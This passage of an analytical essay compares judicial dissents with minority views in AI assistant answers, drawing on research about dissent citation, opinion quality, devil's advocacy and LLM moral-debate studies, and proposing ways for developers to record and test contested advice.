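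The Supreme Court adopted the analysis in one of Justice John Paul Stevens's dissents 17 years after he wrote it. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the Court upheld a Georgia law against sodomy by five votes to four. Stevens argued that a majority's traditional moral disapproval is not enough to justify a law, and that the Constitution protects intimate choices by unmarried as well as married adults. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Court overruled *Bowers* and struck down a Texas law against sex between people of the same sex. Justice Anthony Kennedy quoted both of Stevens's conclusions and wrote that his analysis "should have been controlling in *Bowers* and should control here".

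Even so, it is hard to tell how much the dissent contributed. Kennedy also noted that the number of states with such laws had fallen from 25 to 13, that later decisions had undercut *Bowers*, and that the European Court of Human Rights had rejected its reasoning. Stevens was still on the Court and voted with the new majority.

The history of abortion law gives admirers of Harlan and Stevens reason to be cautious about concluding that the law eventually adopts good dissents. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion by seven votes to two. Justice Byron White called the decision "raw judicial power", and Justice William Rehnquist argued that the right had no basis in American tradition. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Court overruled *Roe*, made a similar argument from history and quoted White with approval. Justice Antonin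 Scalia had already made part of the case for overruling *Roe* in his *Lawrence* dissent, where he argued that the majority's reasons for abandoning *Bowers*, such as the continuing criticism of it, applied at least as well to *Roe*.

Many people who think *Lawrence* ended an injustice think *Dobbs* created one, and many others think the opposite. A dissent becomes law when enough judges agree with it, whether or not they are right. Sometimes this happens mainly because the judges have changed. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the Court adopted the reasoning of a four-year-old dissent and allowed juries in death penalty cases to hear how a murder had affected the victim's family. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in dissent that neither the law nor the facts had changed since the earlier rulings, only the Court's membership.

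### How often later courts cite dissents

Epstein and colleagues used citations to estimate how much influence an ordinary dissent has. They used the same Supreme Court and appeals opinions as for their dissent rates. The Supreme Court opinions came from three terms under different Chief Justices, leaving out tied cases and cases without a majority opinion. The appeals opinions were a random sample of 1,025 from the courts of appeals, each of which covers a region called a circuit, and included 80 cases with dissents.

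| Court that decided the case | Court citing it later | Average citations of the majority opinion | Average citations of the dissent | Dissents never cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | Supreme Court | 7.81 | 0.24 | 175 of 206 |
| Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | 144.96 | 1.54 | 108 of 206 |
| Court of appeals | Same circuit | 13.19 | 0.14 | 72 of 80 |
| Court of appeals | Other circuits | 5.34 | 0.14 | 75 of 80 |

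The Supreme Court rows cover cases with a single dissenting opinion. Courts of appeals have to follow the Supreme Court's majority, so they have little reason to cite its dissents. The Supreme Court may overrule itself, so its own neglect of them is more telling. It was no more likely to cite dissents from cases in which two or more justices wrote them, and in 38 of those 60 cases it never cited any.

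Famous dissents make success look more common than it is, because people remember a dissent when its side later wins. Law students read Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* because of *Brown*, but they rarely read the many dissents that never changed the law. Researchers need to count those too when they estimate how often dissents succeed.

Smelcer (2015), in *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court*, paired 180 dissents published since 1946 with the majority opinions that later overruled the decisions those dissents had opposed. Dissents have the best chance of being useful in such cases, but the overruling opinions cited only 74 of the 180. They cited 46 with approval, two to reject them, and 26 neutrally, for example to support a fact or to show that the earlier vote had been close. The Court adopted the reasoning of at least 15 dissents, nine of them explicitly.

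The share of all dissents that succeed in this way must be much smaller. In the three terms that Epstein and colleagues studied, the justices wrote more than 100 dissents a term. Even at 50 a term, they would write 3,000 in 60 years, and 15 would be half of one per cent of them. This rough estimate is probably low, because Smelcer counted formal overrulings and the Court can adopt a dissenter's view without one.

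### What the counts miss

A dissent can have influence that citations do not show. *Brown* would add nothing to Harlan's citation count, although his dissent had become important to the lawyers attacking segregation. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013) explain in *The Behavior of Federal Judges* that they chose appeals opinions from around 1990 because judges rarely cite such opinions after 20 years. That is sensible for ordinary citations, but a 20-year count would have missed the victories of Harlan and White. In Smelcer's sample, the gap between dissent and overruling ranged from one year to 59.

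Some dissents influence people other than judges. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Lilly Ledbetter had sued too late over years of unequal pay. In her dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg urged Congress to correct the ruling, and Congress did so in 2009. Judges may also use a dissent privately. Smelcer describes an immigration case in which Judge Alfred Goodwin wrote in an internal memo to his colleagues that a dissent by Patricia Wald on another appeals court had refuted that court's majority. A count of published citations would miss this unless the judges repeated the point in their opinion.

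The most effective objections may never become dissents. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a judge who could embarrass the majority can often win a change by threatening to dissent. If so, the objections that are published as dissents are weaker on average, which could help explain why later judges seldom cite them.

A citation can exaggerate a dissent's influence, because judges who have already decided to overrule a case may cite the old dissent only for support. A dissent can also help the side it opposes. When the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal law against recognising same-sex marriages in 2013, Scalia warned in dissent that judges would use the same reasoning against state bans. Later that year a federal judge in Utah agreed with his reading of the decision and struck down the state's ban. Epstein and colleagues describe the general risk that a dissenter who stresses how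 much harm a ruling will do may make it seem broader than it is.

### Which dissents get attention

Smelcer also tested whether a dissent's quality matters. She measured clarity with a formula based on word and sentence length, and legal support by counting the authorities each dissent cited. Overruling opinions were more likely to cite dissents that were easier to read and that cited more authorities. They were less likely to cite a dissenter whose politics differed from the new majority's, but citing many authorities improved a dissent's chances most in those cases.

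Smelcer calls her results mixed because some contradicted her predictions. Her measures are also crude, since a readability formula doesn't measure the quality of an argument. And an important case may attract both a thoroughly researched dissent and more attention later.

*When dissents matter* (Corley, Steigerwalt and Ward, 2023) is a book-length study of which dissents influence later majority opinions. It also uses the justices' private papers, which can reveal influence that leaves no published citation. An earlier article, *Intracourt dialogue* (Corley and Ward, 2020), examined how majority opinions respond to dissents in the same case. Majority opinions were more likely to cite and discuss dissents that cited many Supreme Court precedents, had a negative emotional tone or came from an ideologically mixed group of justices. The result for precedents fits Smelcer's finding about authorities,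 although answering a colleague is different from adopting a dissent years later.

The findings on legal support are a reason for an assistant to include sources when it presents a minority view. The negative tone is a poor model, because although indignation might get a drafter's attention, the daughter asking about her mother's care needs a calm explanation.

A dissent can also help get a case heard. Epstein and colleagues examined requests for Supreme Court review from the 1986 to 1993 terms. The Court agreed to hear 9.0% of cases in which an appeals judge had dissented and 1.7% of the rest. The researchers did not adjust for other differences between the cases, such as importance, but they note that studies that made such adjustments found a similar link.

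### How a dissent leads to a new rule

These histories suggest that a dissent needs four things to change the law:

1. a public record that preserves its reasons
2. an audience with a motive to look for them
3. a later decision-maker who is free to revise the rule
4. a new case that raises the question again

The Court published Harlan's dissent in its official reports from the start, and it was free to overrule *Plessy* at any time. But for much of the early twentieth century few lawyers took an interest in the dissent. That changed when the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, made *Plessy* its target. A tribute to Thurgood Marshall in the U.S. Reports describes how he and his fellow lawyers carried out a "master plan", bringing the cases that laid the legal foundation for *Brown*. These lawyers needed the dissent, and their cases gave the Court an occasion to act on it.

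Even a single court revises some rules more readily than others. Smelcer explains that the Supreme Court is more willing to overrule its readings of the Constitution than its readings of statutes, because Congress can rewrite a statute but can't easily amend the Constitution. Justices are also more willing to drop a rule that has proved unworkable, and more reluctant when people have made plans that depend on it. Epstein and colleagues add that a busy court is less likely to reopen old questions, since following precedent saves time.

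### Where an assistant's minority view stops

Because the daughter's conversation is private, the people who write the assistant's rules will see the minority view in it only if the developer stores the conversation and someone looks. If 100,000 families asked about care homes in a year, one person would need about 1,000 working days to read all the conversations at five minutes each. Another AI model could sort them much faster, but someone would have to decide what it should look for.

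The people who write the rules would learn little from the minority view itself, because a model produced it while following those rules. They would learn more from the daughter's reasons for preferring it, which could reveal a kind of family for which the main advice is wrong.

Finding an audience is also difficult. Few people read Supreme Court opinions, as Columbia Magazine's *Book Review* points out, so dissents depend on a small group of professional readers. Lawyers look for losing arguments because a client may need one. For the care-home question, the nearest equivalents are organisations of older people, carers and dementia nurses, which have reasons to challenge a bad rule. They can't search private conversations, so the developer would have to publish something for them to read.

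A developer can revise its rules more freely than any court because no precedent binds it. OpenAI and Anthropic both published new versions in 2026. But a developer can also change a rule without giving reasons, or keep one without considering the objections. Supreme Court justices who overrule a decision normally publish an explanation, which other justices can attack. The assistant in the daughter's conversation has much less freedom than its developer because it has to follow the rule in force.

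New cases are the easiest part to supply. With 100,000 families a year asking about a care home, one would ask roughly every five minutes. But unlike a losing litigant, who can appeal, the daughter has no obvious way to put her case before the people who write the rules. She might be able to mark an answer as unhelpful, but they couldn't tell from that whether she objected to the rule, the facts or the tone. An assistant could do something like an appeals judge's dissent by flagging, with permission, conversations in which a user explains why the minority view fits better. It would have to do this fairly rarely, since flagging every contested question wouldn't help anyone choose which conversations to read.

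A contested provision in a model constitution would create a public record, and people who can revise the provision would consider it at its scheduled review. They would still need to learn from real cases whether the minority text had worked better than the primary one.

### What to keep, and who should read it

Instead of publishing conversations, a developer could keep one public entry for each contested value question that users often ask. For the care-home question, the entry would contain:

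- the rule in force, with its date and earlier versions
- the main answer and the minority view, each with its reasons and sources
- the factual claims and predictions on which each depends
- short, anonymous summaries of cases in which the minority view seemed to fit better
- every proposal to change the rule, with the drafters' reply

Predictions are worth recording because people can check them later. When the Supreme Court changed its rules on searching containers in cars in 1991, Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the old rules had proved as confusing as the dissenters in a 1979 case, himself among them, had predicted. Supporters of the minority view on care homes might predict that many relatives who follow the main advice will be too exhausted to continue after six months. A survey could test that and show the drafters how common such exhaustion was, though it would not settle the dispute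 about values.

The daughter can agree to share her story in a case summary, but it is also her mother's, and her mother never took part in the conversation. The developer should therefore change identifying details, combine similar cases and leave out any that someone could still recognise. It should also contact a random sample of users who agree to a follow-up. People who report back without being asked will often be those whose decisions went badly, so relying on them would repeat the mistake of judging dissents by the famous ones.

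A small outside panel should read the entries. An independent body would choose and pay its members, who could include older people, family carers, dementia specialists and researchers. The panel should be able to demand a written answer from the drafters by a fixed date. If it had to review thousands of entries, it would face the same problem as a busy court, so it should start with the questions that affect the most people or produce the most serious complaints.

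The developer should also keep rejected proposals in the record. A later panel could then reconsider them when new evidence appeared, and researchers could calculate what share of minority views ever changed a rule. The panel should not treat a high share as success, because drafters can adopt a bad minority view as easily as a good one.

The developer could also test whether minority views affect how drafters revise a rule. It could ask several groups to revise the same rule, give them all the same case summaries and survey results, and show the minority view and its reasons to half of the groups, chosen at random. If the two sets of groups wrote similar rules, the revisions would have depended mostly on the evidence from families, and the developer could spend more on collecting it.

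## Whether a dissent improves the main opinion

A dissent that later courts ignore may still do some good if it leads the majority to write a better opinion. Many American judges think this happens. Ginsburg wrote the majority opinion in the Supreme Court's 1996 decision that the Virginia Military Institute, a state college, could not refuse to admit women. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, and she said his dissent made the published opinion "ever so much better than my first draft".

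Scalia held the same view. *Minority Will?* (England and Clark, 2025) quotes him calling this competition "a sure cure for laziness". He also thought a disproportionate share of the Court's badly reasoned decisions were unanimous.

If the judges are right, an assistant might give the daughter better advice after working through the case against it, even if she never reads that case. But Ginsburg would have revised her first draft anyway, and nobody can read the opinion she would have published if Scalia had agreed with her, so researchers have had to look for signs of improvement in published opinions. Rice and Zorn (2024) point out that earlier work mostly examined outcomes and the decision to write separately, and paid less attention to how disagreement shows in the text.

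### Longer opinions

Length is the easiest feature of an opinion to measure. Epstein and colleagues counted the words in the majority opinions of the cases they had used to study citations.

| Cases | Average words, no dissent | One dissent | Two or more dissents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts of appeals, all | 3,354 | 4,733 | – |
| Courts of appeals, lower court affirmed | 3,046 | 4,690 | – |
| Courts of appeals, lower court reversed | 3,799 | 4,774 | – |
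| Supreme Court, argued cases with signed opinions | 4,308 | 5,041 | 6,177 |

Hard cases tend to divide judges and take longer to explain, so the table alone can't show that dissents lengthen opinions. For the courts of appeals, the researchers adjusted for whether the court reversed the decision below, whether it was hearing the case for the first time, how busy its judges were, which circuit it was in, and whether the case was civil or criminal. After these adjustments, a dissent was still associated with about 1,384 extra words, almost the same as the raw difference of 1,379. But none of the adjustments directly measures how difficult or important a case was, so the true effect may be smaller.

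In their study of the Supreme Court, Epstein and colleagues used later citations as a rough measure of importance. In argued cases, a single dissent that the majority did not mention was associated with a majority opinion only 277 words longer, a difference that could easily be chance. When the majority did mention the dissent, the difference was about 1,000 words. Two or more dissents were associated with about 1,357 extra words, even when the majority mentioned none of them. Concurrences had no clear effect. Epstein and colleagues suggest that many concurring justices are adding a point the majority left out or criticising the dissent, rather than attacking the majority's reasoning.

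These figures suggest that majorities put effort into answering dissents. Epstein and colleagues treat that effort as a cost, and they don't claim that it makes opinions better. A majority's author might use 1,000 words to repair a gap in the argument, or to quarrel with a colleague about a side issue. Some of the best revisions shorten an opinion, as when the author deletes an argument that the dissent has shown to be wrong.

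A long dissent doesn't always get a long reply. In the Supreme Court's recent tariff case, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote 21 pages for the majority, according to the television station KQ2, while the main dissent was 63 pages long.

### What the majority discusses

Other researchers have examined what majority opinions contain. Rice (2015), in *Issue Divisions and U.S. Supreme Court Decision Making*, used software to find groups of words that tend to occur together in the Court's opinions from 1955 to 2009. Each group represents a topic, such as labour unions. The software estimated what share of each opinion concerned each topic, and Rice turned the shares into a concentration score:

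concentration = (sum of the squared topic shares − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*)

Here *k* is the number of topics. Rice set it at 25 and then, as a check, at 100. An opinion about a single topic scores 1, and one spread evenly over all topics scores 0. With 25 topics, an opinion divided equally between two of them scores 0.48, and one divided equally among four scores 0.22.

Rice found that majority opinions covered a wider range of issues when there were more dissents, even after he adjusted for the number of legal provisions at issue, the size of the majority, the length of the opinion and the amount of press coverage before the decision. He thinks the dissents are the cause, because a justice who is losing has a motive to raise a different issue that might tempt someone to leave the majority, and the majority's author then has to address it. But a case that involves many issues also gives justices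 more to disagree about, so the case's complexity could explain both the dissents and the wider discussion.

Rice tried to separate these explanations by measuring how far apart the justices were politically. If dissenters raise new issues to win a vote, they should do it most when even the nearest member of the majority is far from them, because they have little hope of persuading that justice on the original issue. The topics of a dissent differed more from the majority opinion's as this distance grew. The distance between the dissenter and the majority opinion's author made no difference, and concurrences did not show the pattern.

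The result supports Rice's account of what dissenters are trying to do. It is weaker evidence about how majorities respond, because he had only the published opinions and could not see which topics a majority author added after reading a dissent. If majority authors always answered the new issues, the two opinions should cover similar ground. A wider discussion also may not be a better one, since a dissenter can raise an issue to break up the majority even if it does little to clarify the case.

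Integrative complexity comes closer to what the judges mean by quality. It is psychologists' term for how far a text recognises more than one reasonable perspective and explains the trade-offs between them. In *Status and Integrative Complexity in Decision-Making Groups*, Gruenfeld (1993) found that Supreme Court majority opinions that faced a dissent had more of it than either unanimous opinions or the dissents. Liberal and conservative opinions did not differ in complexity once she controlled for whether an opinion came from a divided majority, a minority or a unanimous court.

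Gruenfeld then asked newly formed groups to make a judicial decision in a laboratory, and found the same pattern. The pattern was just as strong when people expressed their views privately as when they did so publicly, so they were not simply trying to look thoughtful. According to Snyder (2004), Gruenfeld's later work found that narrow majorities reasoned in more complex terms than large ones. Majorities also reasoned more dogmatically when they overturned a precedent than when they defended existing law, so facing a dissent did not always make them open-minded.

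Complex reasoning can still be wrong, and it isn't needed for a question with a plain answer, such as whether the advertised dementia supplement works. But an answer to the care-home question is probably more useful if it explains what she would give up by following it than if it lists only the advantages.

*Diversity, Deliberation, and Judicial Opinion Writing* (Haire, Moyer and Treier, 2013) compares courts of appeals panels by who sat on them. Between 1997 and 2002, panels on which most judges were women or members of racial minorities addressed more points of law than panels of three white men. A single woman or minority judge made no difference. The study may show that judges with different backgrounds notice different issues. People sometimes cite it as evidence that disagreement improves opinions, but its main findings are not about dissent, and it can't show what a dissent adds.

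UMass Amherst's *As Supreme Court Decisions Grow Sharper, Study Examines Justices' Calculated Concessions* describes how the political scientists Donald Snyder and Caitlyn Pierce trained an AI model on nearly 9,000 split decisions from 1946 to 2011 to measure how much a dissent or concurrence agrees with parts of the majority opinion. Justices near the ideological centre made more concessions, and concessions were more common when the majority was large and politically mixed. Snyder and Pierce interpret these concessions as attempts to keep influence with colleagues.

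These results concern the people who write separately, so they don't show that majority opinions get better. But an assistant could copy the habit of conceding points. If it began the minority view by accepting that the mother understands the risk, the daughter would see that the real disagreement is about how much that understanding should count.

### The threat of a dissent

Corley and colleagues conclude from the justices' private papers that majorities engage most with dissents that threaten their opinions, and that careful dissenting arguments can persuade the majority. Some of this persuasion happens before publication and may leave no dissent for the public to read.

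Dissent aversion is a judge's reluctance to dissent even when they disagree. A dissent makes work for the majority's author, who may have to revise the opinion and may resent it. Flanders says most appellate judges would much rather join the majority and are willing to reconsider their position before dissenting. A judge who disagrees only mildly will therefore often stay silent. But if a judge who disagrees strongly threatens to dissent, the others may change their votes, narrow the grounds of the decision or soften the opinion's language.

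Epstein and colleagues built a simple model to show roughly how much disagreement could stay hidden. They imagine a court with five judges appointed by Republican presidents and seven by Democratic presidents, who sit in random panels of three. They assume that appointees of different parties disagree in 40% of cases, that appointees of the same party never disagree, and that an outvoted judge writes a dissent a quarter of the time.

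A Republican appointee sits with two Democratic appointees in (7 × 6) ÷ (11 × 10) = 38% of cases, and so dissents in 0.38 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 3.8% of all the cases that judge hears. A Democratic appointee is outnumbered less often and dissents in 1.8%. Across the whole court, about 8% of cases would have a dissent, although the judges would disagree in about 32%. The 8% is close to the real rate for published appeals opinions, but the assumptions are illustrative, so the match does not prove that real judges hide three-quarters of their disagreements.

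Research on real panels suggests that a possible dissenter influences the majority. Epstein and colleagues cite evidence that when two judges appointed by one party sit with one appointed by the other, the majority takes a more moderate position than when all three were appointed by the same party. The third judge can't outvote the other two, but could persuade them or threaten to dissent.

Justice Louis Brandeis often left his dissents unpublished, and his unpublished opinions fill a book. According to Ginsburg, he would withhold a dissent if the majority made the changes he wanted, or if he thought the decision would do little harm. When the majority made changes, his criticism improved the opinion, at least in his view, without the public knowing about it.

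Justices also stay silent to protect a decision. O'Geen and Parker (2015), in *Supreme Court justices cooperate strategically to strengthen coalitions*, examined nearly 30,000 choices over 40 years. They found that justices were much less likely to write separately when the initial majority was small, because another opinion might weaken it further.

This hidden bargaining complicates every comparison between opinions with and without a dissent. A colleague's objections may already have improved some of the opinions without one, in which case the comparison understates what disagreement contributes. The comparison also can't separate the effect of publishing a dissent from the effect of arguing about the draft.

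### When competition helps and when it backfires

England and Clark use a mathematical model to find when a dissent should improve the majority opinion. The model has three judges: the majority's author, a possible dissenter, and a median judge whose vote decides which opinion becomes the court's. Each opinion has a policy position and a quality, *q*, between 0 and 1. Quality means how reliably later courts will apply the opinion as its author intended. Higher quality takes more effort from the author, which the model represents as *c* × *q*².

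In the basic version, the dissent has a fixed chance, *π*, of influencing how later courts apply the law. The dissenter gains *π* × *q* from quality and pays *c* × *q*², so the best choice is

*q* = *π* ÷ 2*c*

If *c* is 1, the dissenter aims for a quality of 0.1 when the dissent has a 20% chance of influence, and 0.2 when it has a 40% chance. A better dissent also appeals more to the median judge. To keep that judge's vote, the majority's author has to write a clearer opinion and move its position closer to the judge's. This version supports what Ginsburg and Scalia said.

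The results are less encouraging when England and Clark assume that a dissent's influence depends on its quality. If a strong dissent may sway later courts, the majority opinion matters less, and its author has less reason to work on it. When the dissenter is further from the median judge than the majority author is, a more extreme author writes a more extreme opinion of lower quality.

England and Clark built on an earlier model by Jeffrey Lax and Charles Cameron, in which competition improves the majority opinion even though nobody writes a serious dissent. The author works harder or makes concessions because the median judge might otherwise vote for a rival opinion. So in theory, the possibility of a dissent could improve the opinion even if nobody writes or publishes one.

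England and Clark assume that judges know one another's preferences perfectly and care only about the future rule, not about who wins the present case. Their model shows that the judges' claim can be true under some conditions, but not how often real courts meet them.

The models and the evidence on bargaining suggest that much of the benefit may come from drafting. Publication could still matter indirectly, because a threat to dissent is stronger when the public would read the dissent. A French judge can criticise a colleague's draft but can't threaten to publish the criticism beside the judgment. An AI model that writes an answer has no colleagues to placate or median judge to win over, so its developer needs some other way to make it take objections seriously.

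### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

A developer could instruct a model to attack the first draft, as organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested how well this works with people. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. The researchers had scripted the other people's arguments.

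Each participant learned that two of the others also favoured low compensation. Depending on the version, a third person agreed with them, sincerely argued for high compensation, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The dissenting arguments were identical, so any difference in their effect had to come from what participants believed about the person making them. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted how many were original and how many repeated what others had said.

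The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, while sincere dissent led them to consider other possibilities. In a later experiment, Nemeth and her colleagues also judged the solutions people proposed, and sincere dissent again did better than assigned dissent. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, she says that people can't really argue with someone who is only pretending to disagree, and that a sincere challenge frees people from the majority's influence even when the challenger is wrong.

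German psychologists tested dissent by asking 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates, a task with a correct answer. They divided the information so that no member could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members began with different preferences chose correctly more often, even when nobody had preferred the best candidate at first. This is better evidence of improvement than any study of judicial opinions, because the researchers could check the decisions. Nobody could check the daughter's decision in the same way, although a more thorough discussion might still turn up facts she had missed.

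An objector's sincerity may not matter for an AI model revising a draft as it does for people. Researchers could repeat Nemeth's experiment by giving models identical objections to their answers, telling half that the objection came from an assigned critic and half that it came from another model that had reached the opposite conclusion. If both groups revised their answers equally well, developers could use assigned critics without losing much.

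### Models that debate moral questions

Developers can also let models argue with each other when they disagree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested this on everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose the 1,000 posts on which readers disagreed most, and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decide who was at fault. The models explained their verdicts and debated for up to four rounds. The researchers told the models to find the correct verdict, and to change their minds if necessary but not just to reach agreement.

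In one format, two models answered at the same time, then read each other's answers before the next round. They agreed immediately on between half and two-thirds of the posts. When they disagreed, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict. It did so on 3.1% of all the posts it discussed with Claude and 0.6% of those it discussed with Gemini. Claude changed its verdict on 28.2% of the posts it discussed with GPT-4.1, and Gemini on 41.2%.

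In the other format, the models took turns, so the second could read the first's verdict before answering. GPT-4.1 became the most likely to conform. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. When neither could see the other's answer, they agreed 66% of the time. When all three models took turns, they eventually agreed on almost every post.

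Much of the agreement among the three models depended on which one went first, so a developer who looked only at the final result might wrongly think that discussion had resolved 1,000 difficult conflicts. In some three-way debates, the order also affected the verdict. With GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, the models cleared the person who wrote the post in over 70% of cases, but this tendency disappeared when Claude went second.

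The models' reasons also became more similar. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model label up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. When two models answering simultaneously disagreed at first but eventually agreed, the overlap between their values grew by 30–60%, compared with 6–17% when they never agreed. One model may have persuaded the other, or may have just adopted the other's reasons along with its verdict.

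When the researchers told models to value consensus as much as correctness, all of them changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often. When told to concentrate on convincing their opponent, the models changed their verdicts and reached agreement less often.

These models are now outdated, and the researchers ran each debate only once. They also did not test whether the final explanations were better than the first ones, so their study leaves the same gap as the research on courts. Still, their results are a reason for developers not to treat agreement between models as proof that an answer has survived serious criticism.

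### Criticism that users never see

A developer could have two models answer the daughter's question separately, so that neither simply follows the other. If their advice differed, each model's reasons would serve as objections to the other's answer. If they agreed, the developer could still assign a critic to find the strongest objection, since two models with similar training may overlook the same thing.

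In response to an objection, the assistant could change the advice, add a condition, or keep the advice and record why the objection failed. Suppose its draft recommends that a woman keep her mother at home, with an electric cooker and a daily carer. The objection is that the mother would be alone at night and her daughter lives an hour away. The assistant might still recommend this arrangement, but only if a neighbour or an alarm service can respond quickly at night. The daughter would get better advice even if she never learned of the objection.

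A fixed word limit would keep the assistant from treating every objection as a reason to write more. The developer should also present the two sides to the model in both orders. If changing the order alone changes the recommendation, the recommendation has no stable basis, and the assistant should probably show the daughter both sides.

To find out whether the criticism helps, the developer could compare three versions of an answer: the model's first draft, a draft it revised without seeing an objection, and a draft it revised after reading one. The second version is needed because revision alone may improve an answer, just as Ginsburg would have improved her opinion even without Scalia's dissent. All three should be about the same length. Dementia nurses, social workers and relatives with different priorities could grade them without knowing which was which. They should look for factual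 mistakes, missed risks, and advice that doesn't follow from the priority it states.

Hidden criticism would at least double the computing needed for each answer, so it makes little sense for questions about recipes or spreadsheets. Hidden criticism also can't settle how much the mother's wish should count against her safety, so the assistant still has to say which it put first.

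## Who dissents when one model writes everything

A critic's objections can help improve a draft even if nobody believes them. But the minority view that the daughter reads, "some people would advise moving her soon", is a claim about people, and it is false if nobody would give that advice. No judge has voted for this view, so she needs some other reason to believe that anyone holds it.

### What a signature adds

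A judge who writes a dissent spends hours on it and irritates the other judges. Epstein and colleagues assume that judges write dissents only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the work and the irritation. If so, readers can infer from a dissent that someone thought the disagreement was worth the trouble. This evidence is imperfect, because a few judges enjoy dissenting. An AI assistant's objection doesn't provide the same evidence, because the assistant can produce one in seconds whether or not anyone holds it.

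A judge's endorsement of an opinion matters more than who wrote it. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, notes that law clerks draft most American opinions, which the judges then adopt as their own. Even Denmark's anonymous dissents each had a judge who endorsed them, but nobody endorses an AI assistant's minority view in this way.

Re, a law professor, imagines a rule under which an approved AI tool would write a dissent from every judicial opinion, whether or not any judge wanted one. He sees several advantages. Judges who received the dissent before deciding would have to deliberate more. When a judge sits alone, with no colleague to dissent, the losing side would still get an opposing opinion. The tool might also show that a unanimous case was harder than it looked, or make an argument that human dissenters avoid because it would embarrass them.

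But Re also thinks that once people know AI can argue well for almost any conclusion in a contested case, they may stop reading the reasoning and look at who wrote the opinion instead. Writing an opinion also tests the judge's position, because judges sometimes find that the opinion they planned "will not write" and change their minds. Re expects this to happen less often when a tool can make a weak position sound plausible. So the fact that an assistant can easily write the case for the care home is no evidence that the case is good.

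### Ask enough people and someone will disagree

A developer could instead ask real people, or several models, and include a minority view whenever one of them disagrees. The trouble with this rule is that disagreement becomes more likely as the developer asks more of them. Epstein and colleagues give a formula for the chance of at least one dissent among *n* judges who vote independently:

chance of a dissent = *d* × [1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

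Here *p* is each judge's chance of voting for one particular side, and *d* is the judges' willingness to dissent when they disagree, from 0 to 1. The term *p*ⁿ is the chance that they all vote for that side, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that they all vote for the other, so the expression in square brackets is the chance of a split. If *p* is 0.9 and *d* is 1, the results are:

- three judges: 1 − 0.729 − 0.001 = 0.27
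- nine judges: 1 − 0.387 − (almost 0) = 0.61

The question is equally easy in both cases, but the larger panel is more than twice as likely to produce a dissent. The same formula, again with *d* at 1, gives the other figures in this table.

| Each judge's chance of favouring one side | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3% | 9% | 63% |
| 0.90 | 27% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 0.70 | 63% | 96% | over 99.9% |
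| 0.50 | 75% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

If judges are reluctant to dissent and act on only a quarter of their disagreements, the 27% falls to about 7% and the 61% to about 15%. Epstein and colleagues used the formula to check whether panel size could explain why Supreme Court justices dissent so much more often than appeals judges. In most of their examples, moving from three judges to nine multiplied the chance of a dissent by no more than about two and a half, but the Supreme Court's actual rate was more than seven times that of the appeals courts. An AI assistant has no colleagues who might resent a dissent, so its developer decides how willing it is to dissent.

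A rule for disclosing disagreement therefore needs a threshold. Suppose a developer asks 100 randomly chosen dementia nurses about the daughter's question. Even if 99% of all dementia nurses would keep her mother at home, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 would disagree. Now suppose the rule required at least 20 of the 100 to favour moving her. The assistant would include that view about 0.2% of the time if 10% of all dementia nurses held it, and about 99% of the time if 30% did.

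Any threshold for how much support a view needs is a choice, and it can exclude views that deserve a hearing. Justice Harlan was the only one of eight justices to dissent in *Plessy*, so a 20% threshold would have excluded his view. A rule based on support therefore needs an exception that considers the reasons for a view. For instance, an uncommon view could qualify if people who reject it still think its reasons are serious.

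### Polling one model

The easiest way to look for dissent is to put the daughter's question to one model 100 times and count the answers as votes. But the formula assumes independent voters, and all 100 answers come from the same model with the same training. The count measures how strongly that model favors one answer, plus some randomness in how it generates text.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared such votes with human ones in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They took 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and reworded them so that models would be less likely to recognise them. They then asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. On the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from OpenAI models differed from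 the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. The models often gave one verdict almost every time, usually that the behaviour was acceptable.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 82% of all the values in their explanations, compared with 35% for people's ten most common. Telling models to answer as people of various ages and genders did not improve on the best results without those instructions. Giving them sets of values drawn from people's own explanations improved the match by 64%, which suggests the missing variety has to come from human data. However, Reddit users do not represent the general public, and the models are now old.

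Developers can also ask a model to predict how people would divide. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on tasks such as identifying hate speech, where human labelers often disagree. On all three of their measures of disagreement, asking a model what percentage of people would choose a label worked better in over 90% of comparisons than asking it for a label repeatedly and counting the answers. But on the examples that divided people most, models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers beat more conventionally trained models in only 18% of comparisons. Training a model to find a single right answer may make it worse at predicting disagreement.

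A predicted percentage is still a guess about how people would answer. It could help a developer decide which questions to put to real nurses, but it can't replace their answers.

### Whether "hard to say" tracks human disagreement

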